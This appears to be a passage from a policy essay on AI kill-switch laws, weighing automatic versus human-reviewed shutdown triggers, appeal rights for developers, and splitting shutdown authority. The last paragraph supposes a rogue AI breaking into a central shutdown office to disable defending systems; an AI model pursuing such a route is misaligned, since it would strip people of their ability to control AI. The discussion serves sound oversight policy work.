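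The harm done by false alarms depends on the response they trigger. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 alerts are real, and that isolating one machine causes a loss of 1 but prevents a loss of 200 if the alert is real. Isolating a machine automatically for all 1,000 alerts loses 1,000 and saves 2,000, so it is worthwhile even though 99% of the alarms are false. Closing a whole datacenter causes a loss of 100 and prevents a loss of 1,000 if the alert is real, so doing it for every alert loses 100,000 and saves 10,000. Automatic triggers therefore make sense for steps that cause little disruption, while more disruptive steps need someone to look at the evidence first. The Kill Switch Act similarly calls for regulators to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version.

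The worry about power is stronger, because an official who can switch off a company's main product has leverage over that company in every other dispute. The Kill Switch Act gives developers weak protection against misuse. A developer's objection goes to the Secretary who gave the order, the order stays in force in the meantime, and the objection counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. Orders under the FRONTIER Act lapse unless the government makes its case again. A law could combine the two approaches by making an order bind immediately but expire within days unless an independent body confirms it. This would barely slow the response to a real emergency.

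Concentrated power would also be a target for the rogue AI. If one office could shut down every large model, whoever broke into that office could turn off the AI systems defending everyone else. Dividing the controls among several offices would make a break-in less useful, but more people would then have to cooperate to carry out a legitimate shutdown.
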